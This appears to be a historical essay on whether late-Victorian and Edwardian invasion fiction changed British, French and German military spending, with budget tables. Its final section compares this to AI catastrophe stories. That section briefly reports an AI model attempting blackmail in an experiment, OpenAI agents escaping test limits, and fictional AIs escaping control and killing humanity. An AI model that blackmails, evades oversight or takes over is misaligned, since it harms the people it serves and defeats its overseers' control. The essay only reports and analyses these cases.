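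Driant's own novel of war with Britain, *La Guerre fatale* ("The Fatal War"), appeared in 1902 and 1903, too late to influence the programme. Over 1,192 pages, France defeats the British, who start the war by attacking the Tunisian port of Bizerte without warning. The novel includes a submarine with one engine for the surface and an electric motor for diving. The French navy had already launched a boat of this kind, the *Narval*, in 1899, after a design competition it had opened in 1896. Driant's modern publisher still counts the novel's submarine among his futuristic weapons.

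Camille Pelletan, who became navy minister in 1902, held back battleship construction and preferred small craft and submarines. This may have pleased readers of *La Guerre fatale*, but a school of French naval officers had been recommending torpedo boats against Britain since the 1880s, and Pelletan, as a Radical politician, had good reason to want a cheaper fleet. In April 1904 France settled its colonial disputes with Britain in the Entente Cordiale, barely a year after Driant had called the British the "eternal enemy". By 1914 Driant had softened toward Britain, though he still complained in his notes that France had moved its fleet to the Mediterranean to please the British.

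### What historians have studied

Historians seem to have paid far less attention to how future-war fiction affected policy in France than in Britain. Clarke, who makes large claims for Chesney, describes Driant's patriotism and enormous output but names no law or budget that Driant changed. Porte explains the Three-Year Law without mentioning Driant, though his account is only a few pages long and could easily have left out a backbencher.

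Much of the writing about Driant is biography, and his death at Verdun influenced it from the start. Jollivet (1918) wrote *Le colonel Driant* as a close friend of the family, and the publisher opened the book with a few words in Marshal Foch's handwriting. A hero who died in the German attack he had warned of is easy to remember as a prophet, which also makes it easy to assume that somebody heeded his warnings. The historian Daniel David has since studied Driant's military, political and literary careers together in a thesis, *Armée, politique et littérature* (1992), and a biography, *Le Colonel Driant* (2006).

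Little research has been done on whether the novels affected policy, so a real effect could easily have been missed. For France, historians could search the papers of the Chamber's army committee and the supreme council for deputies or generals citing Danrit. The known dates and the general staff's own reasons explain the law of 1913 well enough without him, but we can't determine from them whether a deputy who had read *La Guerre de demain* as a boy found Joffre easier to believe.

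## Did military spending rise after the stories?

France's army budget fell while Captain Danrit was becoming well known, from £27.6 million in 1889, when *La Guerre de demain* was appearing, to £23.0 million in 1896. One author in one country proves little, but British figures allow the same comparison over the whole period. If invasion stories regularly led governments to spend more, budgets should have grown fastest when writers published the most stories.

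### Three countries' budgets

Statista has a yearly series for British army and navy spending, credited to Cambridge University Press. Its years appear to be financial years, so 1905 means the twelve months to March 1905. British ministers gave parliament yearly totals in pounds for France and Germany. Hansard lists the army totals from 1880 to 1904, and its *Naval Expenditure for France, Germany, and Russia for years 1889–1903, inclusive* lists the navy totals.

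| £ million | British army | British navy | French army | French navy | German army | German navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 12.1 | 9.4 | | | | |
| 1875 | 14.0 | 10.5 | | | | |
| 1880 | 15.0 | 10.2 | 29.4 | | 18.5 | |
| 1885 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 27.3 | | 18.6 | |
| 1890 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 28.4 | 8.1 | 36.0 | 3.9 |
| 1895 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 10.7 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 33.4 | 7.5 |
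| 1903 | 69.4 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 12.5 | 31.9 | 10.3 |
| 1905 | 29.2 | 36.8 | | | | |
| 1910 | 27.2 | 35.8 | | | | |
| 1914 | 28.3 | 48.8 | | | | |

The foreign figures are rough. Hugh Arnold-Forster, who had written the ironclad story and was by then Secretary of State for War, supplied the army totals but would not guarantee their accuracy. The totals leave out troops in the colonies, and the German ones also leave out about £5 million a year in pensions, according to Hansard's *Army Expenditure of Great Britain, India, France, Germany, Russia, and Japan*. Governments also hid some of their military spending, according to the RAND report *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*. The figures are therefore better for following one country over time than for comparing countries.

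The Boer War accounts for more than half of the British army's spending in 1900 and 1903. The economist Hobson put the army's ordinary cost at £20.6 million in the year to March 1900 in *Imperialism, A Study*. Two years later it was £28.5 million, not counting the £64 million the war cost that year. It was still about £28 million in 1914, so the war left the army costing about £8 million a year more than before. No invasion story preceded a lasting increase in army spending nearly that large.

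### Counting the titles

Derek Linney's database, *Invasion Literature* (2017), lists just under 190 stories from 1871 to 1914, with their dates, languages and imagined enemies. It has eleven from 1871, the year of *The Battle of Dorking*, but only nine in English from the next ten years. Other counts put the total for 1871 above twenty, largely because the criteria for inclusion differ.

In an essay based on similar material, *Victorian and Edwardian Invasion Literature and Russia*, Linney (2015) analysed 135 works, including short stories, where Eby had used sixty. Russia is the enemy in eight of Eby's works and thirty-seven of Linney's, so even the broad pattern depends on the sample. Linney took most of his titles from Clarke's bibliography, *Tale of the Future*, so his database is not an independent check on Clarke. It also has far fewer stories than the four hundred or so that Clarke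 estimated across three languages, and it includes only two of Danrit's novels.

Some dates are also uncertain by a year or so. The database lists *The Last Great Naval War* under 1892, though it came out in 1891, and Le Queux's first invasion serial under 1894, when it was published as a book, though the serial began in 1893.

The bigger problem is that the count gives every title equal weight. *The Battle of Dorking*, which sold 110,000 pamphlets in two months, counts the same as Cassandra's tunnel story, which hardly anyone noticed. A serial that a newspaper's readers followed for months counts the same as a sketch in *Punch*, and later reprints don't count at all. Of the database's 43 English-language titles from 1905 to 1910, only 25 are ordinary stories of invasion or war, while eight are parodies and five are spy stories. Title counts measure how much authors and publishers thought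 they could sell, which is only loosely related to how many people read or believed the stories.

### Four periods compared

The next table shows English-language titles and British spending in four periods. The first spending figure for each period is for the financial year that ended in March of the period's first year, and the second is for the financial year that ended in the March after the period.

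| Period | Titles | Titles a year | Army, £ million | Navy, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1875 | 14 | 2.8 | 12.1 to 14.2 | 9.0 to 10.8 |
| 1882–1886 | 15 | 3.0 | 15.7 to 18.4 | 10.6 to 13.3 |
| 1888–1894 | 19 | 2.7 | 18.2 to 17.9 | 12.3 to 17.5 |
| 1905–1910 | 43 | 7.2 | 29.2 to 27.4 | 36.8 to 40.4 |

Naval spending grew by 42 per cent in the period with the fewest titles a year, and by only 10 per cent in the period with the most. Army spending fell in that last period, although Roberts and Le Queux were campaigning for a bigger army. If the number of stories drove the budgets, we would expect roughly the opposite. But four periods are far too few for a statistical test, and each period has its own complications.

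In the first period, the whole increase in army spending came in the year to March 1872, when it reached £14.7 million. Cardwell had presented the estimates for that year in February 1871, before Chesney's story appeared. Spending then fell to £13.5 million within two years. For the rest of the decade, neither service's spending changed much. Army spending was highest, at £16.9 million, in the year the Afghan and Zulu wars began.

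Six of the seven titles from 1882 oppose the Channel tunnel, so they would not be expected to raise military spending. The database has just one title for 1884, the year of Stead's campaign for the navy, which preceded a much clearer rise in spending. According to Hansard, the navy and its guns cost £16.3 million in 1885–86, up from an average of about £11.4 million a year over the previous four years.

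The increase from 1888 to 1894 is partly due to a change in accounting. Until 1888 the army's budget paid for the navy's guns (Hansard, 1906). Moving that cost to the navy's budget could account for up to a third of the apparent rise, since it had been about £1.7 million in 1886–87. Another error makes the rise look too small. Navy spending in the Statista series barely changes between 1890 and 1894, although the yards were busy building ships under the Naval Defence Act. Hansard (1911) lists separate sums for new warships in those years, starting at £3.2 million in 1890–91, which probably paid for the ships built with the Act's loan.

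Borrowing also affects the last row, because the ordinary figures leave out the loans that paid for docks and other naval works in 1904–5. When an MP asked for a like-for-like comparison, the First Lord gave £39.6 million for 1904–5 and an estimated £39.3 million for 1910–11, according to Hansard (1911). On that basis, naval spending did not rise.

### The cuts of 1905–1908

That comparison leaves out a fall and a recovery. The historian Keith McLay notes that the navy estimates fell by an average of nearly £2 million a year between 1905 and 1908. Admiral Fisher's admirers attribute the fall to his reforms, which included getting rid of obsolete warships and keeping reserve ships ready with partial crews. Including loan-funded works, spending fell from £39.6 million in 1904–5 to an estimated £32.9 million in 1906–7, according to Hansard.

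Yearly spending on new warships fell from £13.0 million in 1904–5 to £8.5 million in 1908–9. *The Invasion of 1910* was running in the *Daily Mail* during these cuts. It ended on 4 July 1906, and that month the government told MPs it was reducing the total cost of its new shipbuilding programme from £9.3 million to £6.8 million (Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906–7*).

Le Queux and Roberts wanted trained men more than ships, so the naval cuts alone do not show that the serial failed. But the army's budget was shrinking too. In February 1908 a cable in Papers Past's *Army and Navy* reported cuts of £301,000 in the army estimates and five thousand men. The navy was to get an extra £900,000.

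The cuts might have been deeper without the serial, and Haldane did worry about public unrest when he defended the 70,000-man standard of home defence. The stories may also have had a delayed effect and helped to produce the increases after 1909. But new stories came out almost every year, so if we allow a delay of any length, we can match a story to every rise in spending. Showing a delayed effect therefore requires other evidence, such as a minister's letter.

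### Wars, rivals and crises

The same events gave novelists plots and ministers reasons to spend, so even a close match between stories and budgets would not show whether one caused the other. In Linney's count, the choice of enemy follows diplomacy quite closely. France is Britain's enemy in ten works from 1901–1905 and in one from 1906–1910, after the Entente Cordiale. Between the same periods, Russia drops from eight works to one, after its defeat by Japan and its 1907 agreement with Britain, while Germany rises from seven to twenty-eight.

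Friendlier relations with France and the weakness of Russia made it easier for the government to cut the navy, because ministers had to consider the combined strength of the fleets it might fight. Novelists still needed an enemy readers would recognise, so they moved on to Germany, and the supply of stories did not fall.

Naval spending grew fastest between the third and fourth periods in the table. It more than doubled between the years ending in March 1895 and March 1905, while English-language authors published 42 titles, or about four a year. The navies of France, Germany and Russia are a more obvious explanation for the increase than the stories.

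| £ million | 1890 | 1892 | 1895 | 1900 | 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, German and Russian navies together | 16.3 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| British navy, financial year starting in April | 15.6 | 15.7 | 19.7 | 29.5 | 35.5 |

The totals are very close, probably by accident, since Britain's official standard covered only two rival navies. British spending was furthest behind in 1892, shortly before the scare that preceded the Spencer programme. Adding the loan-funded ships would close less than half of that gap.

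Foreign fleets may explain the trend in spending, but not why a particular Cabinet agreed to pay. O'Shea argues that Britain would have had a powerful navy regardless, but that public interest strongly influenced its size and composition. He also thinks the scares of 1884 to 1893 broke the Treasury's resistance, which would have made later increases easier to obtain. If so, the scares affected spending well beyond the years immediately around them. However, his evidence concerns scares rather than fiction.

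Campaigners sometimes produced the fiction as well. In 1898 the Navy League, which existed to argue about naval budgets, held a competition with the *National Review*. The winning entry, J. Hampson's *Great Britain vs. France and Russia*, is in Linney's database. When authors wrote because a budget was already in dispute, we would expect their stories to appear shortly before spending decisions even if no minister read them.

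Fiction contributed little to the growth of continental armies. Germany's army budget rose from £19.8 million in 1886 to £36.3 million in 1888, but the database has no German-language story before 1900. Russia's army budget nearly doubled between 1880 and 1904, and the database has no Russian stories at all. Linney mainly collected English books, so these gaps are weak evidence about what Germans and Russians read. The Russian case is still useful because Russia had no elected parliament before 1906, so its ministers did not need to persuade voters to pay.

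Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that the six European great powers raised their military spending by about 50 per cent between 1908 and 1913, while Britain kept its army's budget stable. He attributes the increase mainly to diplomatic crises, including those over Agadir and the Balkans. He accepts that popular pressure was stronger than before, but says this was mainly because the same crises had inflamed nationalism.

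*From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta 2007), a study of sixteen countries between 1870 and 1913, also found that states responded to the threats they perceived and to what potential allies were doing. A novel might have changed how dangerous a neighbour looked, but a statistical study of budgets cannot show whether a minister's fears came from a novel or a naval attaché's report.

### Hirst's panics and the missing year

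Military spending did not follow a single course during and after the panics Hirst described in *The Six Panics* (1913), although he argued that a successful panic always ended in wasted public money. The army and navy together cost £18.0 million in 1848, when Wellington's letter caused a sensation, but only £14.7 million three years later. The effect of the second panic is impossible to separate from that of the Crimean War, which Britain entered in 1854. After the third, spending rose from £20.7 million in 1859 to £29.1 million in 1862, and had fallen only to £25.9 million by 1865. The naval increase after the 1884 panic soon shrank, but after the dreadnought panic of 1909 the navy's budget grew by half in five years. Hirst's sixth panic, about phantom airships, was too recent for him to judge.

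So large increases did accompany some panics, but whether the money was wasted depends on how great the danger was. In *The Six Panics* (1913), the Spectator's reviewer complained that Hirst described the alarm at home but almost nothing of what was happening in the countries that caused it. The reviewer also noticed that Hirst used the word "panic" only when no war followed, although stronger defences might have been one reason for the peace. Hirst could have found some support in the official statement on the 1884 programme, which said that the navy would have gained more strength for its money if "hurry and scare had not attended its outlay". But the statement criticised how the government spent the money and did not suggest that the navy had needed less.

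Hirst's list is also incomplete. He left out the scares of 1888 and 1893, which would have supported his case about spending, and Matin has criticised him for overlooking 1871. Hirst claimed that a *successful* panic ends in waste, which is hard to refute because he could call any panic without a spending increase unsuccessful. Including 1871 would have required him to define success, because the army estimates rose that year but ministers had announced the increase before *The Battle of Dorking* appeared.

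His six panics are poor evidence that fiction had much influence. Three came before Chesney's story, and a newspaper started the fourth, in a year for which Linney lists only one story. The only year in which a large increase in spending coincided with many invasion stories was 1909. Four of the eleven English titles from that year are parodies.

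## What the record suggests about AI catastrophe stories

Writers still try to influence governments with stories of a coming disaster, and since 2025 some of the best known have been about artificial intelligence. An AI catastrophe story describes how advanced AI could cause a disaster, and its author, or someone who uses it, wants to influence policy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed that September. People in government have read both. The tests used for the invasion stories also apply to these two, although the evidence covers less than two years and the officials' private papers are not yet open.

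### Readers in Washington

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. Their scenario, AI 2027, begins with the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 and progresses to machines that do AI research, while an American company races a Chinese one. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and lose control of an AI that kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down in time to prevent this. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that much of the scenario was guesswork, though they had interviewed experts and extrapolated trends. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that very few people were thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, through "actual concrete stories".

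The scenario's best-known reader is US Vice President J. D. Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance did not rule it out, but he worried about what China would do in the meantime.

This is good evidence of attention, of the kind Gladstone gave Chesney, but the administration's policy did not move towards the scenario's safer ending. Pew Research Center (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites his AI Action Plan as an example of policy that favours acceleration over reducing risk. The scenario isn't much to blame for this either, since President Biden had also wanted to keep advanced AI away from China.

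Congressman Brad Sherman's AI bill has a closer link to a story. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, mostly argue their case directly, but the middle of their book narrates how an AI escapes its makers and destroys humanity. Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, describes a bill to fund research into detecting and preventing AI systems that develop goals of their own. The office says that the book's title summarises the risk and that Sherman consulted Soares while developing the bill.

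So the decision-maker himself acknowledges the book, which didn't happen with most of the invasion stories. But Sherman had given a speech about the danger in 2007, so the book can't have caused his worry. He is also asking for much less than its authors, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Sherman's office talks of spending "a few million" dollars and thinks a pause unlikely. Soares may have influenced the bill more as an adviser than as an author. And a congressman can propose a bill without persuading anyone else, so the bill is much weaker evidence than a law or a budget would be.

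Politicians also use stories that were not written to change policy. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned of a rogue AI army by showing a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025). Krishnamoorthi then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require very advanced AI to follow human values and the law. Since he was already working on the bill, he probably used the film as an illustration, much as MPs in the 1870s used the words "Battle of Dorking". Other members asked about an experiment in which a model made by the AI company Anthropic attempted blackmail.

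### Readers in Westminster

In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government how it was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the minister had just pointed to the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, before the AI 2027 scenario was published.

The idea that AI might end humanity had reached ministers before either text appeared. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that people were discussing it in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

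In the Lords, a campaign group's influence is easier to trace than any story's. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the group ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. By July, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI was behind the campaign, and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading it. An MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked the writer of *Driven to Extinction*, another book about AI extinction, for help in preparing, but Westminster Brief shows that he also thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI.

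Much of the political attention to AI risk in 2026 came from warnings and incidents rather than stories. Lord Fairfax of Cameron based a parliamentary question on a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (text on Parallel Parliament). In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits set for a test, and in September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister about it (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of a threat to the human species within ten years above 10 per cent. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Senator Sanders invited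 three experts to brief his colleagues in Washington in September.

An incident, an intelligence warning or an expert's estimate would alone have given politicians enough reason to ask questions. The stories may have helped some politicians imagine what such an incident could lead to. This is plausible, but it would be as hard to demonstrate as the influence of *An Englishman's Home* on the dreadnought vote.

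### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers can test how an AI warning affects people's thinking by giving it to some and withholding it from others, which historians can't do for Le Queux's Edwardian readers. But researchers have mostly tested headlines, articles and talks rather than stories.

The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.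 On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

These effects are small, and participants read very little. They still thought everyday harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe, and the headlines did not consistently make them worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but the results in their article concern beliefs about risk.

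*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three alarming articles. Their views of AI's effect on society worsened, and their confidence in safety testing fell. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, meaning that the answers fitted a change that many times better than no change. Even a small change can produce a large Bayes factor, so this figure doesn't show how much views worsened. The study was inconclusive on whether views changed about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to the catastrophe stories.

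The loss of confidence in testing could affect policy. A reader who decides that tests can't make AI safe might support a ban or conclude that nothing can be done.

Only one of these studies concerns either of the two stories. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about his book and answered questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

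| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, since newcomers had more to learn, but the study is weak evidence of persuasion. The audience had chosen to attend, the study had no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker whose book was under discussion. The "20 per cent" of experts were two people. The attendees were also unusual, since AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

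Changing policy takes people who will act, and the evidence that catastrophe stories motivate them is less encouraging. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested eighteen short messages on 1,063 Americans, repeatedly asking them to choose the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction came last overall. Vivid storytelling did not make up for a weaker subject. The researchers are campaigners who want to change how their own side talks, so they had an interest in the result. Their method also only ranks messages against one another, so an extinction message could finish last and still persuade people.

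A climate experiment comes closer to comparing a story with plain facts. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some of the 1,654 participants read a letter from an imaginary person or child living in the future, and others read a factual report. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policies or donations to a reforestation charity. Most people already know a lot about climate change, so a story about a less familiar danger might do better. A short letter is also a poor substitute for a serial like *The Invasion of 1910*, which readers followed for sixteen weeks.

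### What the older cases suggest

Le Queux had the support of a huge newspaper, yet Britain did not adopt conscription before the war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, but winning more general agreement may do little for its cause. In a 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70 per cent of American voters already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Drawing on surveys in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues find that people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment, and politicians can safely neglect an issue that few voters put first.

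The spy scare of 1909 led to a new office partly because General Ewart sat on the committee and had a proposal ready. ControlAI now has members of both Houses making a specific demand, so it is better placed than an author with many readers and no allies. Kokotajlo's team offered *AI 2027* mainly as a forecast. In July 2026 they followed it with Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the scenario's co-authors, calls the plan "a wish list, a positive vision". A detailed plan gives a sympathetic official something to propose. But if such a campaign succeeds, it will be hard to say how much the story added, because Stead and the admirals got their ships in 1884 without a story.

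Grautoff's *1906* was partly a warning against war, but British navalists could cite it as a sign of German ambition. *AI 2027* carries a similar risk because it also names a foreign rival. It shows a race with China ending in disaster, but a reader who already fears China may conclude that America must win. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests how easily this can happen. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A writer who wants officials' attention therefore has a reason to name a rival, even if he would prefer them to slow down.

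Chesney's argument from mere possibility set no limit on spending, and the problem is worse when the imagined loss is all of humanity. The title *Big bang, low bar* expresses a reasonable rule for deciding what deserves attention, but the rule doesn't settle whether a government should fund research, license companies or seek a worldwide ban. Unlike Chesney, AI writers offer probabilities, though their estimates differ enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. If they are right, drastic measures follow fairly directly, so their critics have to dispute the probability of disaster.

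### Where the comparison breaks down

Most invasion writers wanted their governments to build or recruit more, and officers and manufacturers stood to benefit. Writers who warn about AI often ask companies and governments to hold back. The closest precedent is the Channel tunnel, whose opponents also wanted a refusal and got it. But the British Cabinet could stop the digging at Dover on its own authority. Stopping superintelligence would mean restraining several very rich companies, and other countries would have to do the same. A story as persuasive as those that helped defeat the tunnel might therefore achieve nothing against AI.

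Chesney's readers had just watched Germany invade France, and his critics could look up how many transports had carried an army to the Crimea. Nobody has comparable records of an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to respond to dangers so far from their own experience. They think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion partly because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many remembered cities being bombed. For AI, the closest substitutes for such memories are laboratory tests and incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. People who know the stories may read too much into these, as Edmonds's informants did with German waiters. But other researchers can examine a test's records, whereas nobody could check most of the reports Edmonds received.

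Expertise separates the AI authors from the invasion-scare authors less than it seems to. Kokotajlo worked at a leading AI company and Soares runs a research institute, so they know their subject far better than Le Queux knew his, but Chesney and Colomb were experts too. Officials have reason to listen to experts whether or not they write stories, which makes a story's own effect harder to isolate. Experts also disagree about AI at least as sharply as admirals and generals did about invasion.

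In 1909 a gunmaker like Mulliner could only gain from alarm about the German navy, so ministers knew where his interests lay. An AI company's interests are harder to judge. Alarm may bring regulation, and Sherman's office accuses the industry of spending heavily to persuade people that AI is benign. But a story in which AI soon outdoes every human also gives investors reason to think the product will be immensely valuable. Hoes and Gilardi describe another suspicion, that talk of extinction benefits companies by drawing attention away from harms they are causing now. Their experiments give little evidence that the public is distracted this easily, though they can't rule it out for legislators with limited time.

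### Fair warning or misleading fiction

This record does not show whether AI is dangerous. Haldane's committee acted on reports of a spy network that did not exist, and a government could just as easily ignore a story about a real danger.

People who see the AI stories as fair warning argue that waiting for proof could be fatal. A former British Defence Secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, says he once considered nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity and now puts superintelligent AI on a similar scale. If the danger is that large and unprecedented, a careful scenario may be one of the few ways to think about it before it arrives. Its author has to commit to a sequence of events, which readers can dispute step by step.

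Critics reply that a detailed story makes a weak forecast feel solid. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that both texts depend on the same chain, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethal aims. Every step has to hold, and a reader caught up in the plot may not question each one. But El Louadi overstates the certainty of *AI 2027*, whose authors admitted to guesswork and wrote an ending in which humans keep control. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. That is sensible advice for a critic, but it is hard for an official to use because he or she has to decide how much weight to give the scenario.

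When one of the creators of the AI 2027 scenario moved his forecast later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained publicly. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, said that people had been building their world around "a fantasy". Astral Codex Ten, however, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That success is some evidence that its creators judge the pace of AI well, but much weaker evidence about whether the machines will turn on their makers. Le Queux's readers faced a similar difficulty. Britain went to war with Germany four years after the 1910 invasion he had imagined, but the Germans did not land in 1910 or during the war.
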